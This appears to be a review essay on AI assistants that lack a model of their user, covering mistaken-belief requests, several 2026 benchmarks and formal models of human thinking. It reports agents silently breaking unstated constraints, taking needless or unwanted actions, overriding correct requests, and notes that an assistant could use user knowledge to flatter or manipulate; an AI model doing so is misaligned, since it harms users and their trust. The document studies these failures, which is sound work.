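# AI assistants that lack a model of the user, and whether formal models of human thinking make them safer to work with

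## What it means for an assistant to have no model of its user

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes requests in ordinary language and either answers them or acts on them by editing files, running commands or sending messages. A user model is the assistant's representation of the goals, beliefs, abilities or habits of the person making the request. Researchers in human-computer interaction worked on user models long before language models existed. User models matter more now that assistants can act, because an assistant that misunderstands a request can change or delete something before anyone notices.

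*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of requests that rest on mistaken beliefs, gives the example of a programmer whose Python program stops with the error "module not found". Python programs use packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, and one machine can hold several environments, each with its own copy of Python and its own packages. The programmer concludes that a package is missing and asks the assistant to reinstall it, but the package is present in one environment and the program is running in another. An assistant that simply obeys repeats the installation, reports success and leaves the fault in place.

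### World, belief, request and goal

The case pulls apart four things that usually go together:

- the state of the world: the package is present and the wrong environment is active;
- the user's belief: the package is missing;
- the request: reinstall the package;
- the goal: a program that runs.

Ruan and colleagues write *o* for what the user observed (here only the error message), *b* for the belief the user formed from it and *g* for the request that followed (not the goal). A belief-reality mismatch occurs when an assumption in *b* that matters for the task is inconsistent with the actual state. The programmer reasoned sensibly from *o*, since installing the package would be the right step if it were missing. The request therefore looks normal, and an assistant that checks requests only for clarity will find nothing to ask about.

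A request can also go wrong when all the user's beliefs are true. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. This user may know what is on the desktop, but the request is underspecified. It fits several outcomes, and the assistant picked one the user never meant. A question will usually settle this, because the user knows which outcome they want. A similar question would not help with the missing package. If the assistant asks which version to reinstall, the programmer will name one. To find the fault, somebody has to look at the machine or ask why the programmer wants the package.

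In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) point out that an assistant usually has no information about why a person is doing a task. This information can be missing even when a request is complete and rests on true beliefs. Their example is a request to summarise a report, where the right summary depends on whether the user is preparing for a meeting, drafting a proposal or joining a new project. They define goals as mental representations of desired future states, and describe them as nested, changeable and partly unknown to the person who has them. "The goal" in the list above is therefore a simplification. The programmer wants the program to run in order to finish some analysis, which serves a further goal, and an assistant trying to infer these goals has to stop at some point.

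A user model would not prevent execution errors, which OpenAI puts in a separate category. In these, the assistant understands the task but still gets it wrong, for example by giving an incorrect medication dosage.

The missing package largely belongs in this category too, because the assistant needs no insight into the programmer if it routinely checks which environment is active before installing anything. I suspect the same is true of more cases than enthusiasts for user models would like.

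A user model still helps in two ways. First, the assistant can treat the request as a diagnosis that may be wrong, instead of having to take it as a preference. The difference matters because some users do want a reinstall, for instance after a corrupted download. Second, the model helps the assistant decide what to say afterwards. This programmer does not know that the two environments differ, and the error will probably come back until somebody explains the difference.

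On paper, the large developers already reject plain obedience. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the intended values of its Claude models, says that helpfulness is not "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, an instruction does not apply if the assistant suspects that the instruction is mistaken. Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as these documents describe. To suspect a mistake like the programmer's, an assistant needs some idea of what the user believes. If that idea is wrong, the assistant can override a good instruction and cause harm that obedience would have avoided.

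### What counts as a model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to someone else and to predict their behaviour from them. Psychologists disagree about how people do this. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reviews the main accounts. In one, people hold something like theories about other minds and test them against experience. In another, called simulation, they ask what they themselves would do in the other person's place. Cuzzolin recommends simulation as the starting point for a machine that has no evidence yet about the person it is dealing with. But an assistant has to leave out of the simulation anything the user has not seen. Otherwise, once it has listed the environments on the machine, it will find no reason for anyone to ask for a reinstall.

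For practical purposes, an assistant lacks a model of its user when nothing it represents about the user changes what it does. This definition avoids the contested question of whether language models have a theory of mind. An assistant can lack a user model in this sense and still give good answers to questions about what the user thinks. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent can describe a person's intentions convincingly but keep no stable representation of them, or fail to update it when new evidence comes in.

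A stored note that the user likes short answers counts as a user model under this test because it changes the assistant's behaviour, but it doesn't help the programmer. *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* (2021) contrasts models of knowledge and preferences, which serve to personalise a product, with a "generative user model", which describes how a person's reasoning turns what they want into what they do. An assistant with a generative model can simulate the user's reaction to a suggestion before making it.

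A formal model is a description in mathematics, logic or a program that is exact enough to use for computing predictions or proving properties. In *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) ask for a model that encodes someone's beliefs about the objectives of a task, the state of the world, and how the world changes by itself or in response to actions. They accept any mathematical form that lets one derive decisions from the model.

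A formal model of the programmer could be as small as two possible beliefs, "the package is missing" and "the wrong environment is active", and one rule, that users ask for whatever would repair the fault they believe in. From these, a program can infer that a request to reinstall points to the first belief, and predict that the programmer will not think of switching environments after the next failure unless something changes that belief. But the rule can be wrong, since a user who copied the request from a web forum may hold neither belief. A wrong assumption built into a model is called a misspecification, and exactness does not protect against it, because the program applies a false rule just as precisely as a true one.

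### Misunderstanding in the other direction

Users misread assistants too. A mental model is the user's picture of how the assistant works and what it will do. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good one helps the user interpret and predict the system's operation and know its limits. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a bad one. Programmers use a file named .gitignore to list what their version-control software should leave out, often including files with passwords. A user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on that list may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company, even if the assistant understood the request perfectly.

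Zahedi and colleagues put both directions into one framework. Each side has a model of itself and an estimate of the other side's model, and there is also a true model of the task, which neither side knows. The assistant misreads the user when its estimate of the user's model is wrong. When the user's estimate of the assistant's model is wrong, the user can find the assistant's behaviour surprising or incomprehensible. An automation surprise occurs when a system does something that its user's mental model did not predict. The missing-package case shows why the framework needs the true task model, since an assistant that knew exactly what the programmer believed, but had not checked the machine itself, would confidently reinstall the package.

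The two kinds of error can reinforce each other. Suppose the assistant reinstalls the package and reports that the installation succeeded. A programmer who assumes the assistant would have pointed out a mistaken diagnosis will take the report as confirmation. Researchers who study both directions together use the term "mutual theory of mind", which *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) describes as each party holding a theory of the other's mind and revising it from the other's feedback.

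*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) uses the same idea to criticise the whole enterprise, arguing that collaboration requires systems that support mutual adaptation, not an AI system with a theory of mind. It recommends studying people and AI working on a project together instead of testing the AI in isolation. This objection to isolated tests is persuasive, but it has less force against user models in the practical sense above, which only have to change what the assistant does. It does expose the risk that an assistant that quietly compensates for its user's mistakes will become harder for that user to predict.

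### Two uses for one model

An assistant can use a formal model of the user while it runs, and its designer can use one before release. The handbook chapter *User Modeling* mentions both uses: inferring what a user knows and testing the usability of an interface. The running assistant needs a model that fits one person, often based on a handful of messages. The designer wants to know what many different users would do with a product that none of them has seen.

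If the designer uses a model of human thinking, the assistant may not need to. For example, if the model predicts that people who see only "module not found" will conclude that a package is missing, the designer can add the name of the active environment to the error message. Many programmers would then find the fault themselves, and the assistant would have fewer beliefs to infer. However, *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that models of this kind describe what a user does and leave out what the user and the system do together. A designer who wants to predict misunderstandings therefore also needs a model of the assistant, and an assistant that contains a language model may well be harder to model than the user.

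### What "safer" means

The claim that formal models make assistants safer is only worth arguing about if "safer" refers to something measurable. Three outcomes will do.

Wrong actions taken on the user's behalf are the most direct consequence of an assistant having no model of its user. An action is wrong here if it fails to serve the user's goal, even if it matches the request exactly. Deleting files should count as worse than installing something pointless, because the user may not get the files back. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model that acts by itself should fill in missing details while carefully controlling its side effects in the world, so any gap in a request can lead to a wrong action. An evaluator can count such actions by giving the assistant tasks whose real goal is on record.

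Users also fail to catch some of the assistant's errors. Appropriate reliance means acting on the assistant's output when it is right and not when it is wrong. Mirsky and colleagues say that designing for trust should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. Measuring it requires counting both the wrong outputs that users accepted and the right ones that they rejected, because an assistant that nobody believed would appear perfectly safe on the first count alone.

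The last outcome is that the user loses control or skill. The user loses control when the assistant makes a decision that the user meant to make. Mirsky and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that may move a routine appointment without asking, but perhaps should not cancel an important meeting. Loss of skill shows up later, when the user faces a similar task without help. Mirsky and colleagues warn that success on the immediate task can hide lasting misconceptions and excessive dependence.

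These outcomes can conflict. An assistant that silently switches the programmer's environment has taken no wrong action, and the program runs, but the programmer has learned nothing and may now believe that reinstalling fixed the problem. Asking permission at every step keeps the user in control but tires them. An improvement in one outcome is therefore weak evidence of safety until someone has checked the other two.

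Each step in the work on these problems depends on the one before it. The first is to test whether assistants notice what their users need, because without such tests nobody could tell whether a user model had helped. Next, researchers choose what to represent about the user and what kind of model to use, then fit that model to a person based on what the person does. The fitted model affects what the assistant does only when a rule turns it into a decision to act, ask or do nothing. That rule then has to work inside a language-model assistant, which could also use its knowledge of the user to flatter or manipulate them. Meanwhile, the designer checks the product for likely misunderstandings before release, measures where people trust it wrongly, and looks for faults that ordinary tests miss. Early mistakes can persist through all the later steps. Mirsky and colleagues caution that guarantees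 established for a particular model may fail when the system misinterprets language, lacks relevant information or uses tools that have unexpected effects.

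## Testing whether an assistant understands what its user needs

One way to test an assistant is to describe a person's situation and ask what that person believes. Early studies of language models did this with false-belief tests from psychology. But an assistant can pass such a test and still lack a user model in the practical sense above.

In an example from Ruan and colleagues, a developer's web application connects to its database, but a command-line tool that should use the same settings fails with a certificate error. The developer believes the tool looks for the certificate files in the wrong place and asks for their paths to be rewritten. In fact, the certificate settings never reach the database program that the tool starts. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, described the developer's belief correctly but then recommended rewriting the paths, as if the belief were its own diagnosis.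 The researchers picked this response from several runs because it illustrated the failure well, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

### Requests that rest on a false belief

Their benchmark, BASIS, measures the failure on 390 cases: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about software engineering, 100 about education and 70 about culture. A language model wrote each case from material in an existing dataset, keeping the facts and adding a user whose request rested on a false belief. In one culture case, a home cook who knows miso and instant curry paste tries to make hot-pot broth by dissolving sesame paste in boiling water, but the paste is a dipping sauce. InternLM, one of the weaker models, suggested binding the mixture with egg yolk or starch, while GPT-5 told the cook that the paste wasn't a soup stock.

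The model under test receives the user's observation and request, but not the user's belief or the actual state. Ruan and colleagues compare two ways of prompting it. With separate calls, they ask the model for the user's belief in one prompt, for the user's profile (background, expertise and preferences) in another, and for help with the request in a third, which doesn't include its other answers. With inference-guided prompting, they tell the model in a single prompt to infer the belief and profile and use them in its solution. A second language model then checks the solution against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The table shows the average percentage of criteria met, with each domain weighted equally.

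| Model | Separate calls, no history | Guided, no history | Guided, ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

Guided prompting improved the solution in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and domain. The clearest exception was Claude Sonnet 5, whose score on preferences fell from 31.9 to 27.5. Since both conditions supply the same facts, the gains suggest that models can work out more about their users than they normally use.

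Scores also depend heavily on the domain. Without history, guided Gemini 3.8 Flash met 61% of the criteria on culture but only 29% on preferences. Ruan and colleagues suggest that models already know a lot about software and cultural facts, but that one person's preferences are hard to guess from a single request. Their results with longer histories fit this explanation, since preferences became GPT-5.6 Sol's best domain after ten turns, at 78%.

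To check whether any instruction to think harder would have worked as well, Ruan and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step but doesn't mention the user's beliefs. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 26.0 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 20.7, each less than two points above its score with separate calls. Reasoning about the task in general therefore accounts for little of the improvement.

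They also varied what they told the models about the user. Giving a model the user's actual belief or profile generally improved its solution. Giving it a belief and profile from another case made the average solution worse for every model tested, so the content matters as well as the instruction to think about a user.

Training also helped. Ruan and colleagues built a user model into Qwen3-8B by rewarding it for inferring beliefs and profiles correctly as well as for good solutions. Its solution score rose by about 4 points without history and 9.5 points with ten turns of history. Its score on culture cases rose by 9 points at ten turns even though the training data contained none, which suggests that what it learned was not limited to the domains it was trained on.

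### Whether the prompt gives the answer away

Every BASIS case contains a false belief, so an assistant that contradicted all its users would appear to understand them. This makes the gain from guided prompting hard to interpret, because a model told to consider what the user believes may guess that the belief is wrong. The chain-of-thought comparison can't rule this out, because that prompt never draws attention to beliefs. The comparison with swapped beliefs can't rule it out either, since irrelevant information about the user could hurt performance whether or not the guided prompt also acts as a hint.

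The cases without a history have a related problem. The instructions for writing them required an observation that fits both the user's theory and the real cause, as the error message does in the missing-package example. A model in this test cannot look at the machine before it proposes a solution, so its low score partly reflects missing evidence rather than a failure to understand the user.

A different experiment, by Ruan and colleagues, provides some evidence against the giveaway explanation. They asked groups of AI agents to solve problems in which each agent held part of the evidence. Telling the agents to consider what the others knew raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 67.4 to 75.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 71.5 to 79.2. The agents could benefit from noticing a gap in another agent's information even if none of them held a false belief. However, the instruction also advised them to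 ask targeted questions and share missing evidence, and that advice alone may have produced the improvement.

A convincing test needs to match each case in which the user is mistaken with one in which the user is right. For example, two programmers could get the same error and send the same request to reinstall a package, when one is missing the package and the other has the wrong environment active. The assistant should be free to inspect the machine. If a prompt about beliefs makes the assistant switch environments for both programmers, the prompt has made it more suspicious but no better at understanding users.

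### How often real requests go wrong

Ruan and colleagues also asked people with software expertise to examine 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents from a collection called SWE-Chat. The opening instruction was incomplete in 24 conversations, incorrect in 14 and both in 9. Following it literally would not have fully achieved the user's goal in any of these 47. The annotators traced 25 flaws to the user's limited view of the project and 17 to preferences, experience or other assumptions.

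The agents followed the flawed instruction literally in 22 conversations. In another 16, they asked for clarification but stayed within the user's mistaken framing, much like asking which version of the package to reinstall. They recognised the gap and acted on it in only 9 (19.1%).

These figures are better evidence of a practical problem than the BASIS scores, because the users and their projects were real. But with only 47 cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 10% and 33%. The sample included only conversations of more than eight turns, which probably leaves out many requests that went smoothly. Even in this sample, 77 of the 100 opening instructions contained no material error, so an assistant that challenged every request would mostly waste its users' time.

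### Requests with something left out

For *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and either removed parts of each description or made them ambiguous. They distinguish the goal (what the result should be), the context (which files or sources to use) and the constraints (what the agent may not do). For instance, a request to count the lines in a file might become a request for "a suitable summary", or might name the file but not say what to produce. The researchers tested five models in four harnesses, which are the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its tool calls. They collected 20,160 runs, including repeats.

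Programs checked the files and action logs to see whether each run had completed the original task and obeyed its constraints. The last column below gives the researchers' estimate of the results if someone had answered the agents' questions. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the same system's average result on the full task description.

| What was unclear | Completed (%) | Obeyed constraints (%) | Both (%) | Both, with questions answered (%) |
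|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The agents' behaviour with missing constraints is the most worrying, because a user who checked only the output would have been satisfied. The agents finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every finished task broke a rule that the user had in mind. When goals were missing, most failures were visible as unfinished work, in some cases because the agent had sensibly stopped to ask a question. The agents got no replies during the runs, so their completion rates understate what a careful agent could do with a cooperative user.

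I hesitate to call all of these failures of understanding, because reasoning about a user won't reveal an arbitrary rule that the user never stated.

It is fair to expect an agent in this test to notice when an action might need permission, and to ask. On average, agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the underspecified runs in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. How an agent should decide when a question is worth the interruption is a separate problem.

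Success with clear instructions was a poor predictor of success with unclear ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with full descriptions, but ranked fourth and fifth when something was unclear. Single runs were also misleading. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9% of the unclear tasks, but succeeded in all three on only 11.0%.

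A user can also leave goals out of a request because they have false beliefs about the assistant. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) imagine someone who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the current account, which causes overdraft fees. They formally define a stated goal as misaligned if some sequence of actions, starting from the real situation, achieves everything the user stated but not everything the user wanted.

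To test whether an assistant can work out what its user needs, researchers generated 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks or directing rovers. They hid some of the user's goals by deleting them from the assistant's version of each problem, and added false facts about the starting situation to the user's version. Each language model received both versions, along with the plan the user expected the assistant to follow, and had to name all the user's goals. Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem. It named all the hidden goals, with no extras, in only 15% to 56% of the problems.

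None of the models asked a question on its own. This is weak evidence about their normal behaviour, because the prompt told them to name the goals straight away. When Sikes and Sreedharan prompted the models to ask questions first, Gemma-4-26B identified 55% of the hidden goal sets exactly on block-stacking problems, up from 18%, but Qwen3.5-27B got slightly worse on two of the five problem types. The share of answers with invented goals also rose, from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

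The simulated user, which was also a language model, caused part of the trouble. Some of its answers listed every goal, which left nothing to infer, and others wrongly indicated that there were no more goals. The experiment therefore can't show how much a real person's answers would help.

### Help that nobody requested

Some assistants watch what a user is doing and offer help without being asked. Testing them requires examples of moments when the user needs no help, and BASIS has none. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded over 500 hours of computer use by volunteers, mostly students. They treated the moments when a volunteer turned to a language model as moments of need. For comparison, they chose similar-looking moments when the volunteer did not. A model had to tell the two kinds of moment apart using the five minutes of activity before each one.

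DeepSeek-V3.2, which its developer has since replaced, had the best accuracy from prompting alone, at 64.4%. Its precision (the share of its offers that came at a moment of need) was 60.8%, and its recall (the share of needs it caught) was 81.1%. These figures imply that about half the test moments were moments of need, and that the model would have interrupted at roughly half of the others. In ordinary work, where moments of need are rarer, a larger share of its offers would be unwanted. The measure also misses the need for help with mistakes people haven't noticed, because they don't ask for it.

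Step-by-step reasoning often made results worse. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's recall from 85.7% to 99.0% but cut its accuracy to 50.8%, about what it would have scored by always offering help. It cut Qwen3-VL-8B's recall from 94.4% to 17.1%. Tang and colleagues observe that the models' reasoning tended to focus on problems the user might have later instead of what the user needed now.

In *PROEVENT*, Li, Pan and Wang (2026) found that a more specific kind of reasoning can prevent false alarms. Their agents read a user's chat messages and keep the user's calendar up to date. The false detection rate is the share of cases needing no change where the agent made one, and the missed need rate is the share of cases needing a change where it did nothing. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a false detection rate of 96.5% and a missed need rate of 21.9%. GPT-5.1 had a false detection rate of 24.0%. People doing the same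 task had a false detection rate of 0% and a missed need rate of 1.6%.

Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to decide first whether any action was necessary sharply reduced its false alarms. The paper's text reports a fall from 93.4% to 40.8%, but its results table shows a fall from 96.5% to 26.5%, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Encouraging the same model to be more proactive reduced missed needs to 1.4% but left false alarms at 96.9%, so reporting only missed needs would have made the change look like a great success.

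An assistant may also need to ask about something that doesn't matter yet. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who avoids crowded events but never mentions it. The assistant handles several everyday requests, then accepts an invitation to a crowded event while the user is offline. The paper's benchmark has 20 simulated users with 284 such rules in total. The assistant can ask questions during a learning phase but must act alone in a later test phase.

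Telling the assistant the relevant rule raised its success in the test phase by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points across eight models. Part of this gap comes from how Wu and colleagues chose the test tasks, since they kept only those that a simulated assistant usually passed when it knew the rule and failed when it didn't. Prompts encouraging the models to ask recovered at most 15.5% of the gap. The benchmark also records whether the assistant asked, whether its question uncovered a rule, and whether it later applied what it had learned. Wu and colleagues identify acquiring the information as the main obstacle. This differs from the database example, where the model had worked out the user's belief but failed to look beyond it.

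### Understanding over a conversation

People who talk for a while build up common ground, the information that each knows the other has, which lets them say less. A user who writes "invite the same people" expects the assistant to remember who came last time. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-5.1 often overlooked calendar changes phrased this way. On a set of these difficult cases, replacing the indirect wording with names raised the share of changes it made from 56% to 76%, and adding a reminder to update the calendar raised it to 88%. GPT-5.1 could evidently work out many of these changes, but without the reminder it did not treat the message as calling for one. Qwen3-32B made no more of the required changes with the same reminder than without it.

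Models also failed to account for whose calendar they were editing. When a user called Jerry wrote that he would no longer attend an activity, the models often removed him from the list of participants but left the activity in his calendar. This edit matches the wording of the message but makes no sense from Jerry's point of view.

Small mistakes add up over a conversation. After all the changes, GPT-5.1 got 57.3% of individual events entirely right but only 26.7% of complete calendars, compared with 90.5% for people. A test that scores each reply separately would miss much of this.

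The trend in the BASIS histories is more encouraging, with much better solutions after five or ten turns. The improvement can't all be credited to a better understanding of the user, because each failed remedy the simulated user tries also reveals more about the actual fault. Over ten turns, GPT-5.6 Sol's solution score on preferences rose by 49 points, while its score for identifying the user's belief rose by 25.

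These tests measure what the assistant understands or does but not what the user understands afterwards, so an assistant could get full marks for switching the programmer's environment without telling them.

### Simulated users and automatic judges

Simulated users make large tests practical, but they may behave more predictably than people. In BASIS, the instructions for generating a history required the simulated user to act consistently on the false belief and to keep it when a remedy first failed. Real users change their minds, try things at random and follow advice they only half believe, which makes their beliefs harder to infer.

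Tang and colleagues found that people turned to language models in bursts separated by long gaps, whereas a language model simulating the same people spaced its requests far more evenly. This difference also affected training. Llama-3.1-8B reached 74.0% accuracy in judging when to help after training on 741 real examples, but only 62.1% after training on the same number of synthetic ones.

Li and colleagues rewrote 50 of their generated chats by hand, keeping the meaning of each message, and the model's output changed in 6 cases. It changed in 8 when they ran the original chats again, which suggests that the synthetic wording had little effect. The synthetic behaviour may matter more, and this check did not test whether real people make and cancel plans as the simulated ones do.

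Judging also introduces errors. Qwen3.8-27B, the language model that scored BASIS, was also one of the models tested. People who checked 300 of its judgements agreed with its solution scores 83.3% of the time, which is enough to trust large differences between models but not small ones. When a task leaves files or logs, programs can check the outcome directly, as they do in the work of Huang and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues.

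### Testing one's own assistant

A team can run a useful test with a few dozen tasks from its own product.

1. Choose tasks whose real goal is on record, preferably from past conversations with users who agreed to this use.
2. Write each task in matched versions: one in which the user's belief is true, one in which it is false, one with a necessary detail removed, and one in which the user needs no help. Keep the wording of the request the same in the true and false versions, and let the assistant inspect the files or settings that distinguish them.
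3. Run every version with the assistant's normal prompt. In a separate session, ask what the user believes and wants, so that the question cannot influence the assistant's actions.
4. Repeat the runs with a prompt that tells the assistant to consider the user's beliefs, and again with a general instruction to reason carefully.
5. Answer the assistant's questions, using a person or a script that knows only what the user would know.
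6. Run each version at least three times. Score actions from files and logs where possible, and have a person who doesn't know which prompt was in use check a sample of the rest.

The rates to record are these:

| Rate | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Mistaken obedience | False-belief cases in which the assistant carries out the request and leaves the real problem in place |
| Mistaken override | True-belief cases in which the assistant rejects or changes a correct request |
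| Unused inference | Cases in which the assistant names the false belief when asked but fails to act on it, out of all those it names correctly |
| Missing question | Cases with a necessary detail removed in which the assistant neither asks for it nor finds it |
| Needless question | Complete requests about which the assistant asks anyway |
| Broken constraint | Runs that violate a limit the user had in mind, including runs that finish the task |
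| False alarm | Moments needing no help at which the assistant steps in |
| Missed need | Moments needing help at which the assistant does nothing |

The team should report the number of cases with every rate. Ten failures in 50 cases give a rate of 20%, but the true figure could easily be as low as 11% or as high as 33%. If a prompt about beliefs reduces mistaken obedience but increases mistaken override by a similar amount, the team should not count the change as an improvement in understanding.

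## Choosing what to represent about the user, and in what kind of model

An assistant could try to represent almost anything about its user. In *Embodied AI Agents*, a research programme from Meta, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) list attention, short-term and long-term memory, immediate intentions, long-term goals, emotions, beliefs about the physical world and beliefs about what other people think. They note that the list is incomplete. But an assistant often has only a few messages to learn from, and it can get each extra item wrong. The practical test for a user model, whether it changes what the assistant does, also applies to each item in the model.

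In the missing-package case, the programmer's goal passes this test, because someone who wants a running program needs different help from someone who wants to replace a corrupted download. So does the belief that the package is missing, which the assistant has to correct before the requests to reinstall will stop. The programmer's memory matters too, because someone who switched environments this morning and forgot needs only a reminder, while someone who has never heard of environments needs an explanation. The assistant also has to consider what the programmer expects it to do. If it changes the environment without saying so, a programmer who was waiting for an installation may think it ignored the request.

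Limits on memory, attention and time also affect what a person's actions reveal. *Modeling needs user modeling* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2023) describes a chemist who improves a molecule in small steps, staying with familiar kinds of molecule, though a completely different kind might be better in theory. An assistant that ignored the chemist's limits could conclude that the chemist had considered the alternative and rejected it. But according to computational rationality, the theory that people act as well as these limits allow, the chemist may never have considered it.

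### A correct plan that baffles the user

Human-aware planning is a branch of AI in which a system takes the people around it into account when choosing its actions. Kambhampati (2020), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, describes an earlier, simpler version of the framework that Zahedi and colleagues use. The assistant and the user each have a model of the task, which contains goals and the actions available for reaching them. The user also has a model of the assistant, and the models are nested because the assistant keeps an estimate of what the user thinks it wants and can do.

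In Kambhampati's example, a commander outside a disaster site directs a robot searching for injured people. Both start with the same map. The robot then finds debris blocking the shortest route and takes a longer one. This is the best plan available, but the commander's map still shows the shortest route as open, so to the commander the robot appears to be going the wrong way.

Suppose the short route normally takes 5 minutes, clearing the debris would add 15, and the detour takes 9. If the robot clears the debris, it arrives after 20 minutes but does what the commander expects, which Kambhampati calls explicable behaviour. A planning program can weigh this against the detour by adding a penalty to any plan that departs from the expected one. The robot should clear the debris only if avoiding the commander's surprise matters more than arriving 11 minutes sooner. That seems unlikely during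 a rescue, unless a surprised commander would call the robot back.

The robot can also take the detour and explain it. Kambhampati treats an explanation as the smallest change to the user's model of the assistant that would lead the user to expect the actual plan. A program finds this change by searching through corrected versions of the user's model. The robot may have discovered a dozen errors in the map, but it needs to report only the debris. If the commander also believed in a 7-minute route that the robot had found flooded, the robot would have to report the flood too, because otherwise the commander would expect it to go that way. Sometimes a slightly slower plan is better because it takes less explaining.

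Switching the programmer's environment is a similar plan, correct but puzzling to someone who asked for a reinstall. The assistant could explain it in one sentence by saying that the package is already installed in the other environment.

The explanation is only as good as the assistant's estimate of what the user thinks. The commander and the robot began with the same map, which gave the robot a reasonable default estimate, but an assistant meeting a new programmer has none. Zahedi and colleagues found that the systems they reviewed for correcting a user's view of a task all assumed that the assistant already knew what that view was.

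Designers must also decide how deep the nesting should go. Zahedi and colleagues stop at each side's model of the other, on the grounds that people rarely reason through many more layers. Çelikok and colleagues go a little further, with four levels of user model:

| Level | What the model assumes about the user |
|---|---|
| 0 | The user has no goal and simply reacts, as in most recommender systems |
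| 1 | The user has a goal but does not think of the assistant as having one |
| 2 | The user interprets the assistant's suggestions as serving a goal |
| 3 | The user also expects the assistant to infer goals from what the user does |

The higher levels matter when users adapt their behaviour to the system. People sometimes click "like" on a video partly to influence what the site will recommend next, but a low-level model treats the click only as a sign that they liked the video. A programmer who has noticed that the assistant asks fewer questions after a confident request may write "I've checked, just reinstall it" without having checked.

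### Goals the user cannot state

Çelikok and colleagues, from Samuel Kaski's group at Aalto University in Finland, also question whether users can say what they want at the start. Drug designers don't yet know all the properties they need in a molecule, and can't easily put into words some of what they do know. If a program requires a full specification, they will give it an imprecise one, and any gap lets the program find a molecule that meets the specification but is useless to them. The group concludes that the assistant should infer the goal during the work, by suggesting molecules and observing how the designer responds. To interpret those responses, it needs some idea of how the designer thinks, since a designer may reject a molecule because it is toxic, because it is unfamiliar, or because they didn't see the point of the suggestion.

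This is a good argument against relying on clarifying questions alone. The drug designer, unlike the user with the cluttered desktop, may have to see several wrong molecules before knowing what was wrong with them.

Çelikok and colleagues claim that, if the assistant does this properly, the result will be the same as if the user had fully specified the goal in advance. That is hard to reconcile with their observation that goals can change as users learn. If a user forms the goal partly in response to the assistant's suggestions, there is no earlier goal to recover, and different suggestions might have led to a different goal. The assistant should therefore treat an unsettled goal differently from a settled one that it has not yet identified, for example by offering a wider range of options.

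### Four kinds of model

Once designers know what to represent, they need a model that can produce the predictions they want.

**Probabilistic models of goal-directed action** assume that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals, given what they believe. A program can then use inverse planning to infer the goals and beliefs that would best explain a person's actions. *Building machines that learn and think with people* (Collins, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) describes two such systems. WatChat helps programmers whose code has produced a surprising result. It represents possible misconceptions as buggy programs, infers which one would have led the programmer to expect a different result, and explains the error. CLIPS interprets instructions during a shared task. If a cook says "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?", CLIPS can infer that they are making pizza together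 and help with that goal. A language model estimates how likely the cook would be to say this under each possible intention, and CLIPS combines these estimates with the actions it has observed.

**Cognitive architectures**, of which ACT-R and Soar are the best known, are programs that simulate general mental processes, such as retrieving a memory or selecting the next step. A researcher adds the knowledge needed for a particular task and runs the program to predict what a person would do. ACT-R can also predict how long each step will take. A designer could use it to estimate whether users will still remember a warning when they need it. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes ACT-R researchers, stresses that such theories rule out some patterns of behavior. No serious theory allows a memory of an event to become more available merely because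 time passes, or people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. The drawback for assistants is that someone has to write the task model, and an open-ended conversation has no fixed procedure to write down.

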